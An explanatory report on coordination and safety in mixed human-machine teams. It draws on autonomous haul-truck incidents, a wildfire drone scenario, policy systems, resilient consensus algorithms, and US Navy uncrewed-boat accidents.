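Generalists also sometimes sent vehicles to the same contact as a teammate while another contact had none. In one case, an operator whose three vehicles were all idle tried to claim four contacts that teammates had already taken. Teams that exchanged more chat messages tended to assign vehicles sooner (a correlation of −0.43 between messages and waiting time). The messages may not have caused the improvement, and reading them takes attention, so two operators can probably supervise fewer than twice as many machines as one.

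## What team members must know about each other's plans

In Gao and Cummings' simulation, operators who sent vehicles to the same place only lost some time. Doing so is much more dangerous when one vehicle has a driver and the other is a haul truck weighing hundreds of tonnes. They can collide even if each follows all of its rules.

### The haul truck and the water cart

On the night shift of 16 August 2014, autonomous trucks were hauling waste at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. The control room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The truck turned into the path of a crewed water cart coming the other way. The cart's driver tried to avoid the truck, but they collided. The driver suffered minor injuries and the truck was significantly damaged, according to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report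 No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator.

The truck's route was in the control system, and the control room operator had just ordered the turn, but the driver of the water cart didn't know about the turn. The intersection was defined only in the control system. It had no sign or ground markings, and nobody had told the drivers what it was for. The driver could follow the truck's path on a display in the cart, but WorkSafe WA found that the driver was not fully aware of that path at the time.

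The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it couldn't respond in time. If such a truck takes one second to start braking and then decelerates at 2 m/s², it needs about 42 metres to stop from that speed, and the other vehicle may still be moving towards it.

The coordination constraint that failed was that the two vehicles must not be on the same stretch of road at once. The driver could satisfy it only by knowing where the truck was about to go. WorkSafe WA doesn't list a broken road rule among the causes.

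The regulator blamed the mine's process for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The obvious remedy is to mark an intersection on the ground, and tell the drivers about it, before anyone releases it to the trucks. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the following year, lists almost exactly this failure among the risks a mine should consider: "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground". It recommends a formal process for approving and communicating such changes.

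### A recurring kind of incident

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) examined 53 official summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common kind, which accounted for 18 incidents, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line, the stretch of route the truck is cleared to drive. The vehicles collided in seven of those 18.

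Crewed vehicles in these areas have a screen that shows the permission lines, but drivers can still misunderstand a truck's plan. Several had trouble with the screen. One couldn't find the truck's line, zoomed out to look for it, and then saw the truck's headlights turning towards him. The vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. Another was concentrating on a screen between the front seats, outside his normal field of view, and came within about 4 metres of a truck. A water cart driver misread a truck's location at night while a light tower shone into the windscreen.

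In one near miss, a truck was turning right when a light vehicle came from the opposite direction and drove straight through the intersection, less than 10 metres away. The site's rules required the light vehicle to give way. Its driver may have understood the truck's plan, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. Relying on that would be risky on a wet road, since ten of the other incidents involved trucks that lost traction.

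These summaries cover a selection of reported incidents and omit the hours the trucks worked, so they don't show that autonomous trucks are more dangerous than crewed ones. McNinch reports in *Machine Situational Awareness* that incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell from 590 to 51 per million hours as autonomous haulage came in. A comparison over several years at one mine can't isolate the effect of the trucks, but a fall of more than 90% is large. Automation probably removed many of the old kinds of accident and made misunderstandings between crewed and uncrewed vehicles a larger share of those that remain.

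#### What mines ask of crewed vehicles

Mines deal with this mainly by keeping people and machines apart. Machines may work without a driver in an autonomous operating zone, but people still have to enter it for inspections, repairs and road maintenance (New South Wales Resources Regulator, *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant*, 2020). The regulator wants mines to assess how people and vehicles enter and leave the zone, which road rules apply there, and how someone may safely approach a machine.

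The Western Australian code recommends access controls, training for work inside the zone, and rules for interactions between crewed and autonomous equipment. It also suggests mines consider separate roads for crewed light vehicles. A driver would therefore typically need permission to enter, training in the local rules, and a way to follow the trucks' movements.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) names five critical controls against collisions between autonomous and crewed equipment, including the mine's layout, separation, and collision avoidance technology. None is explicitly about telling drivers where the autonomous trucks will go. The regulator's much longer guide to mine traffic, *Roads or other vehicle operating areas* (2025), describes nine layers of defence but excludes autonomous vehicles from its scope.

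*Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2025), a final draft of a new traffic code from the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, says that a mine's traffic plan needs to cover who has priority at intersections. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped the water cart's driver, who had no sign that there was an intersection.

### Observability, predictability and directability

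In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that designers have paid too much attention to what a machine can do alone. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of both and still be a bad teammate. In joint activity, what one member does depends on what another does, much as a musician must play the same piece differently in a duet than in a solo.

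Teamwork requires abilities that come in matching pairs. If a driver needs to know a truck's status, the truck must be able to report it. For an operator to help a robot find its way, the robot's navigation software must be able to accept the help. Johnson and colleagues want designers to identify these dependencies first and then build the machine's autonomy around them.

Later work on coactive design asks for three properties, which Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, summarise. Roughly, they are:

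- Observability: teammates can find out a member's status and what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: teammates can anticipate a member's actions well enough to rely on them.
- Directability: a member can direct others' behaviour, and others can direct its behaviour.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes another mining incident, in which a lack of observability nearly injured two workers. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed, so two autonomous trucks stopped, as their procedure for lost communications required. Two workers went to recover the trucks by hand, but the trucks drove forward as the workers tried to board. Someone standing beside a stopped truck may be unable to tell whether it is safely switched off or will drive away as soon as it can. A mode indicator, such as a coloured light on the outside,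 can show the difference. It should show whether the truck is able to move, since workers can already see that it has stopped.

The 2014 collision was a failure of predictability. Even an accurate map of both vehicles' current positions wouldn't have shown the driver that the truck was about to turn. The permission line on the screen gives the driver this information, and so does a signposted intersection, even when the driver isn't looking at the screen.

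During the San Francisco power cut, firefighters and dispatchers could see that Waymo's cars were in the way and predict that they would stay there, but they lacked directability because they often had to wait on an overloaded hotline to get the cars moved. In a mine, a stop button in each crewed vehicle could let the driver halt nearby trucks without calling the control room. The New South Wales guideline lists autonomous stop systems among the matters to assess. The button gives the driver authority only to stop the trucks, which avoids most arguments over who controls the route, but stopping is not always safe. In one of the Western Australian collisions, a truck's wheels locked when it braked for a water cart that had been wetting the pit.

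### Coordination by plan and by feedback

A team can make its members predictable by deciding beforehand who will do what, or it can let them adjust to one another as they go. Stensrud and colleagues compare these approaches for an F-35 fighter and its "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that work with it against an enemy's air defences. A wingman can fly ahead and find the radars and missile launchers, so the F-35 spends less time within their range.

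Under coordination by plan, the wingman might survey five known radar sites in a fixed order while the pilot approaches from another side. Neither has to send many messages, because each knows roughly where the other will be. Under coordination by feedback, the wingman reports what it finds, and both change their routes in response. This works better if a launcher has moved, but the pilot has to read the reports while flying a fighter.

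Stensrud and colleagues connect these approaches to three ways of designing a team. With levels of automation, designers or commanders assign tasks to the machine beforehand, so the team relies mostly on the plan. Coactive design relies more on feedback. Mixed initiative falls between the two, with each member contributing what it does best at the appropriate time. The researchers expected feedback to become more valuable as the environment became more complex (more radars, launchers and command posts, with more connections between them) or more dynamic (a more variable threat from enemy fighters).

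They then rated the designs, drawing on workshops with military officers:

| Environment | Levels of automation | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | High coordination, medium cost | Very high coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, high cost |
| High complexity | High coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |

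Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the case largely fits their theory, but the ratings are less clear. Coactive design gets the lowest coordination score in both rows, and its only advantage in a complex environment is lower cost. The ratings fit the theory better when the threat changes quickly, where the coordination score for levels of automation falls to medium while the score for mixed initiative stays high. The researchers acknowledge that these are preliminary judgements, and nobody flew the missions. The ratings give some reason to add feedback when the situation changes quickly, but little reason to drop the plan just because the situation is complicated.

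### Plays

Stensrud and colleagues suggest combining the approaches with a playbook, an idea from Miller and Parasuraman. A play is a named pattern of action that the whole team has learned, as in team sports. When the operator calls a play, everyone knows roughly what will happen, and each machine works out its own details. Plays saved effort for the commander of the hundred-robot swarm, and they also help teammates who never give orders.

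Suppose the wildfire team defines a play called "west pass", in which Survey 1 enters the airspace above the strip from the west, flies east below a certain height, and leaves to the north within 60 seconds. The software chooses the speed and camera angle, and may shift the track by up to 50 metres to see around smoke. When the ground operator calls "west pass" on the radio, the helicopter pilot knows which side to stay on without hearing a list of waypoints.

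The team can decide what a play should fix by asking whether a teammate would act differently if the detail changed. The camera angle doesn't affect what the pilot does, so the software can choose it. The exit direction has to be part of the play, because the pilot may be approaching from that side. If a software update made Survey 1 leave to the south, the name would mislead the pilot. The team would need to agree on the change first, just as the mine needed to mark the intersection before a truck used it.

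#### The price of improvisation

The more freely a machine improvises, the less its teammates can predict. They then have to leave it more room or ask for more frequent reports. Let v be Survey 1's top speed and t the time since the pilot last learned its position. If Survey 1 may fly anywhere, it can be up to v × t from where the pilot last saw it. To respect the 500-metre limit, the pilot has to stay at least

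500 + v × t

metres from that point. At 20 metres per second, this gives:

| What the pilot knows about Survey 1 | Largest error | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|
| It is flying "west pass", within 50 metres of the expected position | 50 m | 550 m |
| It may fly anywhere, and reports its position every 5 seconds | 100 m | 600 m |
| It may fly anywhere, and reports its position every 30 seconds | 600 m | 1,100 m |

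A good plan and frequent feedback can therefore partly replace each other. The arrangement in the first row needs almost no messages, but it fails if Survey 1 abandons the play without telling anyone. The second gives the software much more freedom, but it needs a working data link and the pilot has to keep checking the position reports. In the third, improvisation takes up so much airspace that the helicopter may not be able to reach the strip.

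Improvisation may still be worthwhile, since a surprising route could produce much better photographs. Search argues for tolerating surprising agents because of benefits like this. But even when the operator approves of a surprise, the pilot also has to deal with it and may have to go around.

In combat, a team may also want its drones to be unpredictable to the enemy. Teammates can still work with a drone whose route looks random from the ground if the software has planned that route beforehand and shared it with the fighter. But if the drone chooses its route as it flies and keeps radio silence, its teammates know no more about where it will go than the enemy does.

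### Writing the rules down as policies

Plays describe what members will do. A team also needs rules about what they may do and what they have to tell each other. KAoS is a software system that stores such rules, called policies, separately from the robots' own programs and enforces them while the team works. It has two main types:

- An authorisation permits or forbids an action in a given situation.
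- An obligation requires an action in a given situation, or waives the requirement.

For example, an authorisation could forbid Survey 1 to enter the airspace above the strip without the ground operator's approval, and an obligation could require it to tell the pilot whenever its route changes. Because the policies are separate from each robot's program, a new robot can join the team under the same rules, even if another company built it. Operators can also change a policy during a mission without rewriting the robot's software.

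Policies can contradict each other. The wildfire team might forbid unnecessary messages to the pilot during a drop and also require a message about every change of route. KAoS includes tools to analyse policies and resolve such conflicts before Survey 1 changes route during a drop and its software has to break one of the rules.

#### The search on the pier

Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used KAoS in a field exercise on Bravo Pier, at the naval air station in Pensacola, Florida. Two people and five ground robots had to find and catch a human intruder hiding among buoys, pallets and small structures. One person, the Commander, directed the search from a place without a view of the pier. The other, the Lieutenant, worked beside the robots with a laptop in a backpack. Both could give orders by speech or on a map.

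The Commander asked which robots were available and what sensors they had, then formed two teams with two robots each, one led by a robot and the other by the Lieutenant. The Commander sent the teams to secure opposite sides of the search area and created a policy by voice that required each team to report when it was in position. The search began after both had reported.

The policies also covered routine teamwork. Robots had to acknowledge orders, report when they finished a task, and notify the team leader if their status changed. They didn't have to acknowledge or report actions that the person could see directly. This exception avoids many messages, but it is risky if "could see" means only that the robot is in view. The person may be looking elsewhere, as most of the Toulouse participants were, and on a burning ridge smoke may hide the robot.

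The team found the intruder in a place with narrow passages. The Lieutenant tried to send in a fifth robot, the tBot, which could get through them. KAoS blocked the order because the tBot wasn't on his team, and he heard a spoken message that he lacked the authority. He asked the Commander, who assigned the tBot to his team. The Lieutenant then steered it with a joystick and caught the intruder.

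The refusal came with a reason, so the Lieutenant knew whom to ask. It also caused a delay, which was acceptable for a man stuck among obstacles but might not be for two aircraft about to pass too close to each other. The exercise showed that people could form teams and change rules by voice while real robots were working. It didn't compare the team with one that had no policies, so we can't tell how much the policies helped. The system relied on a central directory of members and their abilities, so a failure there could have affected the whole team.

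### One override in the wildfire team

One override can make several other people's plans unsafe. Suppose Survey 1 has finished its pass and its software is taking it north, out of the airspace above the strip. The ground operator has told the pilot that the strip is clear. She then looks at the last photograph again and sees something that may be a firefighter. She overrides the software and sends Survey 1 back for another pass, which will take a minute.

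She has the authority to do this, and it is probably the correct decision. But three teammates are acting on the old plan. Survey 2's software is about to fly it across the strip at the same height, because Survey 1 should be gone. The helicopter is 2,500 metres away, flying in to drop its water. It will reach the 500-metre limit in (2,500 − 500)/40 = 50 seconds if Survey 1 stays near the middle of the strip. The incident commander intends to send a crew onto the strip in two minutes, when the drop should be over.

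For each of them, the latest safe moment to hear about the change is

time until the old plan becomes unsafe − time needed to respond

With some invented response times, the deadlines are:

| Teammate | Old plan | Unsafe after | Time to respond | Latest moment to hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey 2's software | Cross the strip | 15 s | 2 s | 13 s |
| Helicopter pilot | Fly in and drop the water | 50 s | 15 s | 35 s |
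| Incident commander | Send the crew onto the strip | 120 s | 30 s | 90 s |

The operator can keep everyone safe by contacting the team in order of deadline. Suppose each call takes 10 seconds and a command to Survey 2 takes 5. If she starts with Survey 2, it has its command after 5 seconds, the pilot knows after 15, and the commander knows after 25. If she calls the commander first, as she might naturally do because he is in charge, then the pilot, Survey 2 gets its command after 25 seconds, 10 seconds after it has started to cross.

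The operator also needs to tell the pilot both that Survey 1 is still above the strip and that people may be in the strip. If she mentions only the aircraft, the pilot might wait for it to leave and then drop the water on the firefighter. She should explicitly withdraw her earlier clearance and have the pilot repeat the message back.

It would be better if she didn't have to remember any of this. An obligation in Survey 1's software could require it to announce every override to all three at once, so that she would only have to check that the two people have understood. The software could also hold the new order until Survey 2 acknowledges the announcement. An extra pass can wait a few seconds for that, but an override that turns Survey 1 away from the helicopter can't. In an emergency, Survey 1 has to move first and announce the override afterwards.

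The team can also make the old plans safer when an announcement is forgotten or delayed. Survey 2's software was going to cross the strip because enough time had passed for Survey 1 to leave. If it had to wait for a message that Survey 1 had left, a missing or late announcement would keep Survey 2 outside the strip instead of sending it into occupied airspace.

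## Keeping coordination when links or members fail

Survey 2 can wait outside the strip until it receives a message that Survey 1 has left. But if Survey 1's radio has failed, that message never comes, and the helicopter pilot still needs to know where Survey 1 is going.

A team can also lose coordination when a member keeps communicating but sends false information, because of a broken sensor or an attacker. Or the team may split into groups that can communicate internally but not with each other. Teammates usually notice within seconds when a member goes silent, but they may never notice that its information is false. After a split, each group may think the others have failed.

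### When a member falls silent

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its data link follows a preset lost-link procedure. It usually holds its position, returns to where it took off, continues with its plan, or lands. This is similar to a planned transfer of authority to the machine after a set time when an operator is slow to respond, except that the operator can't take the decision back.

Suppose Survey 1 loses its link 100 metres above the middle of the strip. The helicopter is 2,500 metres away, flying in from the lake at 40 metres per second, and its pilot expects Survey 1 to finish its pass and leave. Each procedure can go wrong:

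| Procedure | What Survey 1 does | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circles above the strip | The helicopter reaches the 500-metre limit in 50 seconds, and Survey 1 is still there |
| Return | Flies at 20 metres per second to the truck, which is parked near the lake | The two fly head-on and reach the limit in (2,500 − 500)/(40 + 20) = 33 seconds |
| Continue | Finishes its pass and leaves by the last route it received | If the operator has just changed the exit from north to south, Survey 1 may leave on the side the pilot thinks is clear |
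| Land | Descends at 2 metres per second, which takes 50 seconds | It is in the air until the helicopter reaches the limit, and may come down on a firefighter |

The operator can't be sure that her last command arrived before the link failed, so if Survey 1 continues its plan, neither she nor the pilot knows which plan that is. This weakens the case for continuing, which otherwise looks best because the pilot expects it.

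The choice of procedure probably matters less than whether the pilot knows it. After a minute of silence, Survey 1 could be 1,200 metres from its last known position, so a pilot who doesn't know the procedure has to stay 1,700 metres from that position. A pilot who knows the agreed route only has to stay 550 metres from Survey 1's expected position along it. The team could agree before each pass that if Survey 1 goes silent, it will leave to the north and circle in the holding area, because circling above the strip would be a bad choice.

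The operator and the aircraft also have to agree that the link is lost, which is hard because a link can fail in one direction. If the truck's transmitter fails, Survey 1 receives nothing and leaves for the holding area, while the operator still receives its pictures and doesn't know why it isn't following her commands. If Survey 1's transmitter fails instead, the aircraft still receives the truck's messages and continues its pass. The operator, who receives nothing, may tell the pilot that Survey 1 is heading for the holding area. To prevent this, each message can include the number of the last message received from the other side. Survey 1 would then detect that its reports were not arriving.

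A short lost-link timer makes the aircraft leave whenever the ridge briefly blocks the signal. With a long one, everyone is uncertain for longer, and at a closing speed of 60 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 300 metres for each extra five seconds.

If the helicopter's radio fails, its crew can still see and decide, but they can't communicate their decisions to the drones. The sensible default is for both survey aircraft to leave the strip and the route to the lake.

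### When the team splits

Suppose smoke and terrain cut the radio links so that the pilot can reach only Survey 1, while the operator can reach only the incident commander and Survey 2. Suppose also that the team lets the pilot use the tablet when the truck is silent. The operator thinks Survey 1 is lost and sends Survey 2 to photograph the strip. The pilot thinks the truck is out of action and sends Survey 1 there. Both groups have followed a reasonable rule for a silent teammate, but they have sent two aircraft into the same airspace.

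One remedy is to let a group use the strip only if it contains more than half of the team's five members. Two groups can't both have a majority, so at most one may enter. In this case the operator's group keeps the strip and the helicopter has to stay away, even though the team's job is to drop water.

The team could instead give the strip to whichever group can talk to the helicopter. There is only one helicopter, so this rule also prevents two groups from both claiming the strip, and the operator can apply it by checking whether the pilot answers. Nobody would run into the helicopter, but it still couldn't drop its water, because only the operator may declare the strip free of firefighters.

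Both rules have a gap at the start, because the groups don't detect the split at the same moment. Expiring permissions can close this gap. If permission to be above the strip lasts 60 seconds, an aircraft that receives nothing further must leave within that time. The other group waits 60 seconds, plus a margin for differences between clocks, before it sends anyone in. This leaves the airspace empty for about a minute. When the groups reconnect, the software should also discard any expired orders still waiting to go out, or Survey 1 might follow an instruction from before the split.

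### When a member reports falsehoods

Suppose the wildfire team now has five survey aircraft, which fly side by side and need a common height so that their photographs match. They can agree on one without a central computer. Each aircraft broadcasts its preferred height to its neighbours (the aircraft that can hear it), then moves to the average of its own value and theirs. After enough rounds, they all have the same height.

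This breaks down if one member doesn't play along. A single aircraft that keeps repeating the same value can drag all the others to it, as LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, point out. They propose a small change to the averaging, called the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced rule, or W-MSR. It assumes that at most F members misbehave and that nobody knows which. In each round, every normal member does the following:

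1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Among the values larger than its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest of the values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own, using either equal or unequal weights.

Take F = 1. An aircraft prefers 100 metres and its neighbours report 98, 101, 103 and 500. It drops 500 and 98, and with equal weights its new value is

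(100 + 101 + 103) / 3 = 101.3 metres

A plain average would have given 180.4. The aircraft reporting 98 probably sent a genuine value, but W-MSR discarded it because the algorithm cannot distinguish genuine extreme values from false ones.

If at most F neighbours send false values, any false value above all the honest ones is among the F largest and gets dropped. Likewise, any false value below all the honest ones is among the F smallest and gets dropped. The remaining values are therefore within the honest range, and so is the new average. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this holds in any network. A lying neighbour can still shift the others' values within that range.

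#### Who has to hear whom

Staying in the honest range doesn't guarantee that the aircraft ever agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each aircraft hears the other three in its own group and two in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 100 metres, the other at 120, and F = 2. Each aircraft receives two values that differ from its own, treats them as extreme and drops both. No aircraft ever changes height, even though all eight are honest and all the radios work.

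This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing five members. Older methods can handle two members that send false information in such a network, but they need more than local knowledge, such as the separate paths that messages can take. W-MSR is simpler but needs better-placed links.

LeBlanc and colleagues work out exactly which links a team's network needs when at most F members of the whole team misbehave and each of them sends the same information to everyone. The condition applies to every pair of groups with no member in common. Either every member of one group must hear from at least F + 1 members outside that group, or at least F + 1 members across the two groups must each hear from that many outside their own group. A network that meets this condition is called (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

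Three aircraft that all receive each other's messages pass the test for F = 1. If a ridge blocks the radio link between two of them, the group fails, because those two receive messages only from the third aircraft and have no second source to check them against.

The guarantee depends on what is assumed about the liars. A hijacked aircraft that broadcasts by radio sends every neighbour the same value, but over separate data links it could report 90 metres to one and 110 to another, which LeBlanc and colleagues treat as a harder case. The team may also have more than F liars in total, but no more than F within earshot of any one member. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) shows that the team can then still agree under a stricter condition, which is that of any two separate groups, at least one has a member who hears 2F + 1 members outside it.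 If F = 1 and every aircraft hears every other, this takes five aircraft. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) restates a result that some networks never agree if they meet the condition with only 2F in place of 2F + 1. Later work such as *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) lets members relay values over several hops, so they don't depend only on those they hear directly.

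W-MSR also works only for decisions where any value between the members' starting values is acceptable, such as choosing a common height. A team can't use it to choose whether to pass the helicopter on the left or the right, because a course between the two could lead into the helicopter. Blending an operator's command with the software's has the same problem.

### When the outlier is right

Now suppose the 500 came from the ground operator. The helicopter is about to fly in at 100 metres, and she wants every survey aircraft to climb out of its way. W-MSR drops her order in every round, so the aircraft settle at about 100 metres, the height she wants them to leave.

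The rule is working correctly, because the operator states one value and ignores everyone else's, as an attacker would. Staying within the honest range is also a weak guarantee of safety, because that range was safe only until the helicopter needed it.

She could get the order through by having more members repeat it. If an aircraft at 100 metres receives 98, 101, 500 and 500, it drops 98 and one of the 500s, and moves to (100 + 101 + 500)/3 = 233.7 metres. So for F = 1, two sources are enough if both relay the order correctly, but the team needs three if one may send a false value. If the same aircraft receives 500, 500 and a false 0 from three relays, it drops the 0 and one 500, and climbs to 300 metres. With only two relays, reporting 500 and 0, it would drop both values and stay at 100 metres. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) sets out the conditions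 under which a whole network running W-MSR can follow a leader's value.

#### Trusting one source

Giving an order by repeating it is slow, so the operator could instead sign it with a secret key, and each aircraft could check the signature. The aircraft would then treat a signed height as an order and climb directly to 500 metres, while still using W-MSR for things they measure themselves, such as wind. If they only kept the signed value from being dropped, they would average it with the rest and spend several rounds at heights that nobody wanted.

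A signature shows whose key signed an order, but not whether the order is sensible or recent. An attacker could record Monday's order to descend to 100 metres and replay it on Tuesday, and the signature would still be valid. Orders therefore also need a serial number and an expiry time.

The larger problem is that a trusted source brings back the weakness that W-MSR removed. Somebody who steals the operator's key or takes over her console can send all five aircraft to any height with one message. Raising F won't help, because the aircraft no longer compare this source with any other. Three relays wouldn't help either, since all three would repeat the false order.

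The team could require a second signature, for instance from the incident commander. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being in the wrong hands, the chance that both are is 0.01%. The chances aren't independent if both consoles run on the same network. A second signature also takes time, and an aircraft in the helicopter's path shouldn't have to wait for one before moving away. It seems reasonable to accept one signature for an order that takes an aircraft away from the helicopter and require two for an order that brings it closer. At a lower level of the control system, monitors that enforce separation can block the worst commands, whoever signed them.

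The attacker may also deceive the operator rather than the aircraft, by showing false positions on her screen. She would then send dangerous orders without knowing it. Her best check is a source the attacker probably doesn't control, such as a voice call to the pilot, which goes over a different radio. The pilot can look out of the window to check what her screen shows.

### Crews whose machine teammate fails

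When people do part of the coordinating, a crew also has to work around a failure by talking to each other. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) analysed two experiments in which crews of people and a machine teammate, played by a person, operated a simulated drone. The researchers introduced automation failures (roughly, faults in the equipment) and autonomy failures (roughly, faults in the machine teammate).

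Each crew received separate scores for the mission as a whole, how efficiently it dealt with its targets, how many failures it overcame, and its resilience. Other measures tracked how quickly the system reorganised after a failure, both in the vehicle, the controls and the crew's communication individually and in all three together. The crews reorganised more during failures than in routine flight. The timing of the reorganisation correlated with efficiency and the resilience score in both experiments, but less consistently with the mission score or the number of failures overcome.

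A supervisor could in principle use such a measure to see that a crew is struggling while there is still time to help. But the wildfire team would care most about overcoming the failure, and that is one of the scores to which the measure was more weakly related.

A related study, listed beside *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* in the US National Science Foundation's public archive, looked at what such crews said to each other. Two participants worked as navigator and photographer, and an experimenter played the "AI" pilot. The best crews were better at adapting their communication to the difficulty of the failure, and asking for information seemed particularly important. Only the most severe failures required crews to communicate more efficiently.

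#### Training

The same archive lists a training experiment with 30 teams of three, each including an experimenter who played the machine. Some teams received coordination training, in which the machine teammate demonstrated timely exchange of information. Others received trust training, which emphasized the machine's limits, and the rest received control training.

The teams with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures. Their members also volunteered more information relative to how much they asked for. In the teams with trust training, reported trust in the machine held up better over time. But these teams performed no better than the control group, so learning that a teammate may fail apparently didn't teach them what to do when it did.

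Volunteering information and asking for it probably solve different problems. In the wildfire team, Survey 1 can report its exit direction on every pass without being asked, which covers the needs everyone can foresee. If it malfunctions and stops reporting, someone has to notice the missing reports and ask.

These results call for some caution. If the teams were split evenly, each group had only ten. The training experiment also appears to be the second of the two experiments that Grimm and colleagues analysed, so it is safer not to count it as separate confirmation. A person playing the part of a broken machine may also recover in ways that real software wouldn't.

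In another study in the archive, 22 newly formed teams held a briefing before each of six missions in a simulated ground combat vehicle. Teams whose members spoke about equally in the briefings tended to perform better and show more resilience, while the total amount of talk hardly mattered. This may be because good teams hold better briefings. Even so, the pilot has to take part in the wildfire team's briefing, because that is when the team would agree where Survey 1 will go if it goes silent.

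### The drone boats off California

Two accidents in 2025 involved US Navy tests of uncrewed boats. People sometimes describe them as two collisions, but one was a capsizing.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation had found an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy didn't say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

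In July, during another test, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials worked on a software problem, a second boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters broke the story in August 2025 and verified videos of the crash. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed.

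The videos show what happened in July, and the Navy's statement gives a preliminary cause for the June accident. The explanation covering both accidents is much less certain. One unnamed person told Reuters that the accidents stemmed from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. Two other unnamed people said the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris says it stands behind the safety of its product, and the pause doesn't show that its software caused the crash.

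No official finding on the July collision appears to have become public since. The Navy reorganised its uncrewed programmes in late 2025, but this followed an audit whose classified version dated from March, before either accident, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that by July 2026, BlackSea's boat had taken part in its first live-fire exercise and US forces had used three of Saronic's Corsair boats in combat. The Navy evidently trusts the boats more now, but this doesn't show what went wrong or whether anyone fixed it.

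If the unnamed source is right, the team in the July crash failed to respond to a member that had dropped out, because the second boat either didn't know that the first had stopped or didn't act on it. At 22 knots, the speed BlackSea uses when quoting its boat's range, a boat covers about 340 metres in 30 seconds. A team that shared positions only every 30 seconds would need wide gaps between boats or a good sensor on every bow.

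The June accident is closer to the one in which the haul trucks drove forward while two workers tried to board. An uncrewed vehicle can still respond to a command while under tow. A physical switch that disconnects the engine would protect the people in the towing boat whether the command came from a person, a fault or an attacker.

In a similar accident in 2024, an autonomous vessel in test mode hit a rowing boat. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that Coast Guard investigators advised owners to review operator training and consider a minimum number of observers, especially for tests that require crews to reduce a vessel's safety features.

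### Whether diversity helps

The main argument for building a team out of different assets is that identical ones can fail for the same reason. Smoke that blinds one ordinary camera, for example, blinds every camera of the same kind. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible differences into three kinds. Members can differ in nature, meaning their behaviour or role, even if their hardware is identical. They can also differ in structure, such as a fixed-wing aircraft and a quadcopter, or in operational space, such as air, land and water.

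They define a swarm's resilience as the ratio of its performance under a failure to its normal performance, averaged over the types of failure. Suppose the wildfire team can buy four aircraft. An aircraft with an ordinary camera photographs one strip an hour, and one with a thermal camera, which works through smoke, photographs half a strip an hour.

| Team | Strips per hour, normally | After losing the aircraft it can least spare | In thick smoke | Resilience |
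|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary cameras | 4 | 3 | 0 | (3/4 + 0/4)/2 = 0.375 |
| Two ordinary, two thermal | 3 | 2 | 1 | (2/3 + 1/3)/2 = 0.5 |

The mixed purchase gets the better resilience score, although it does worse on a clear day and after losing an aircraft. The score divides by normal performance, so a team can raise it by performing worse in normal conditions. It also counts each type of failure equally, however rare. The thermal cameras increase the total number of photographs only if thick smoke covers the ridge more than half the time. They may still be the right choice, because the helicopter can't drop its water if it has no photographs.

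The small simulations by Joshi and colleagues don't really test their conclusion that diverse swarms are more resilient. In one, a swarm covers an area faster after some of its members become faster. In another, a drone maps obstacles more quickly with a ground vehicle's help than alone. Both comparisons add capability as well as diversity, and a swarm of only the faster drones would presumably have covered the area even sooner.

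The reviewed field evidence is better. In an underground DARPA competition, dust degraded the cameras but left laser sensors largely unaffected, so teams with both could keep operating. When one team lost some of its flying scouts, walking robots with other sensors partly made up for the loss.

Diversity can also make a single loss much worse. Joshi and colleagues note that if one high-flying aircraft relays radio traffic for all the others, its failure can split the swarm. Members with the same hardware can swap roles, so another aircraft can take over as relay. But an aircraft with an ordinary camera can't replace one with a thermal camera, so the team needs at least two of any specialized member it can't do without.

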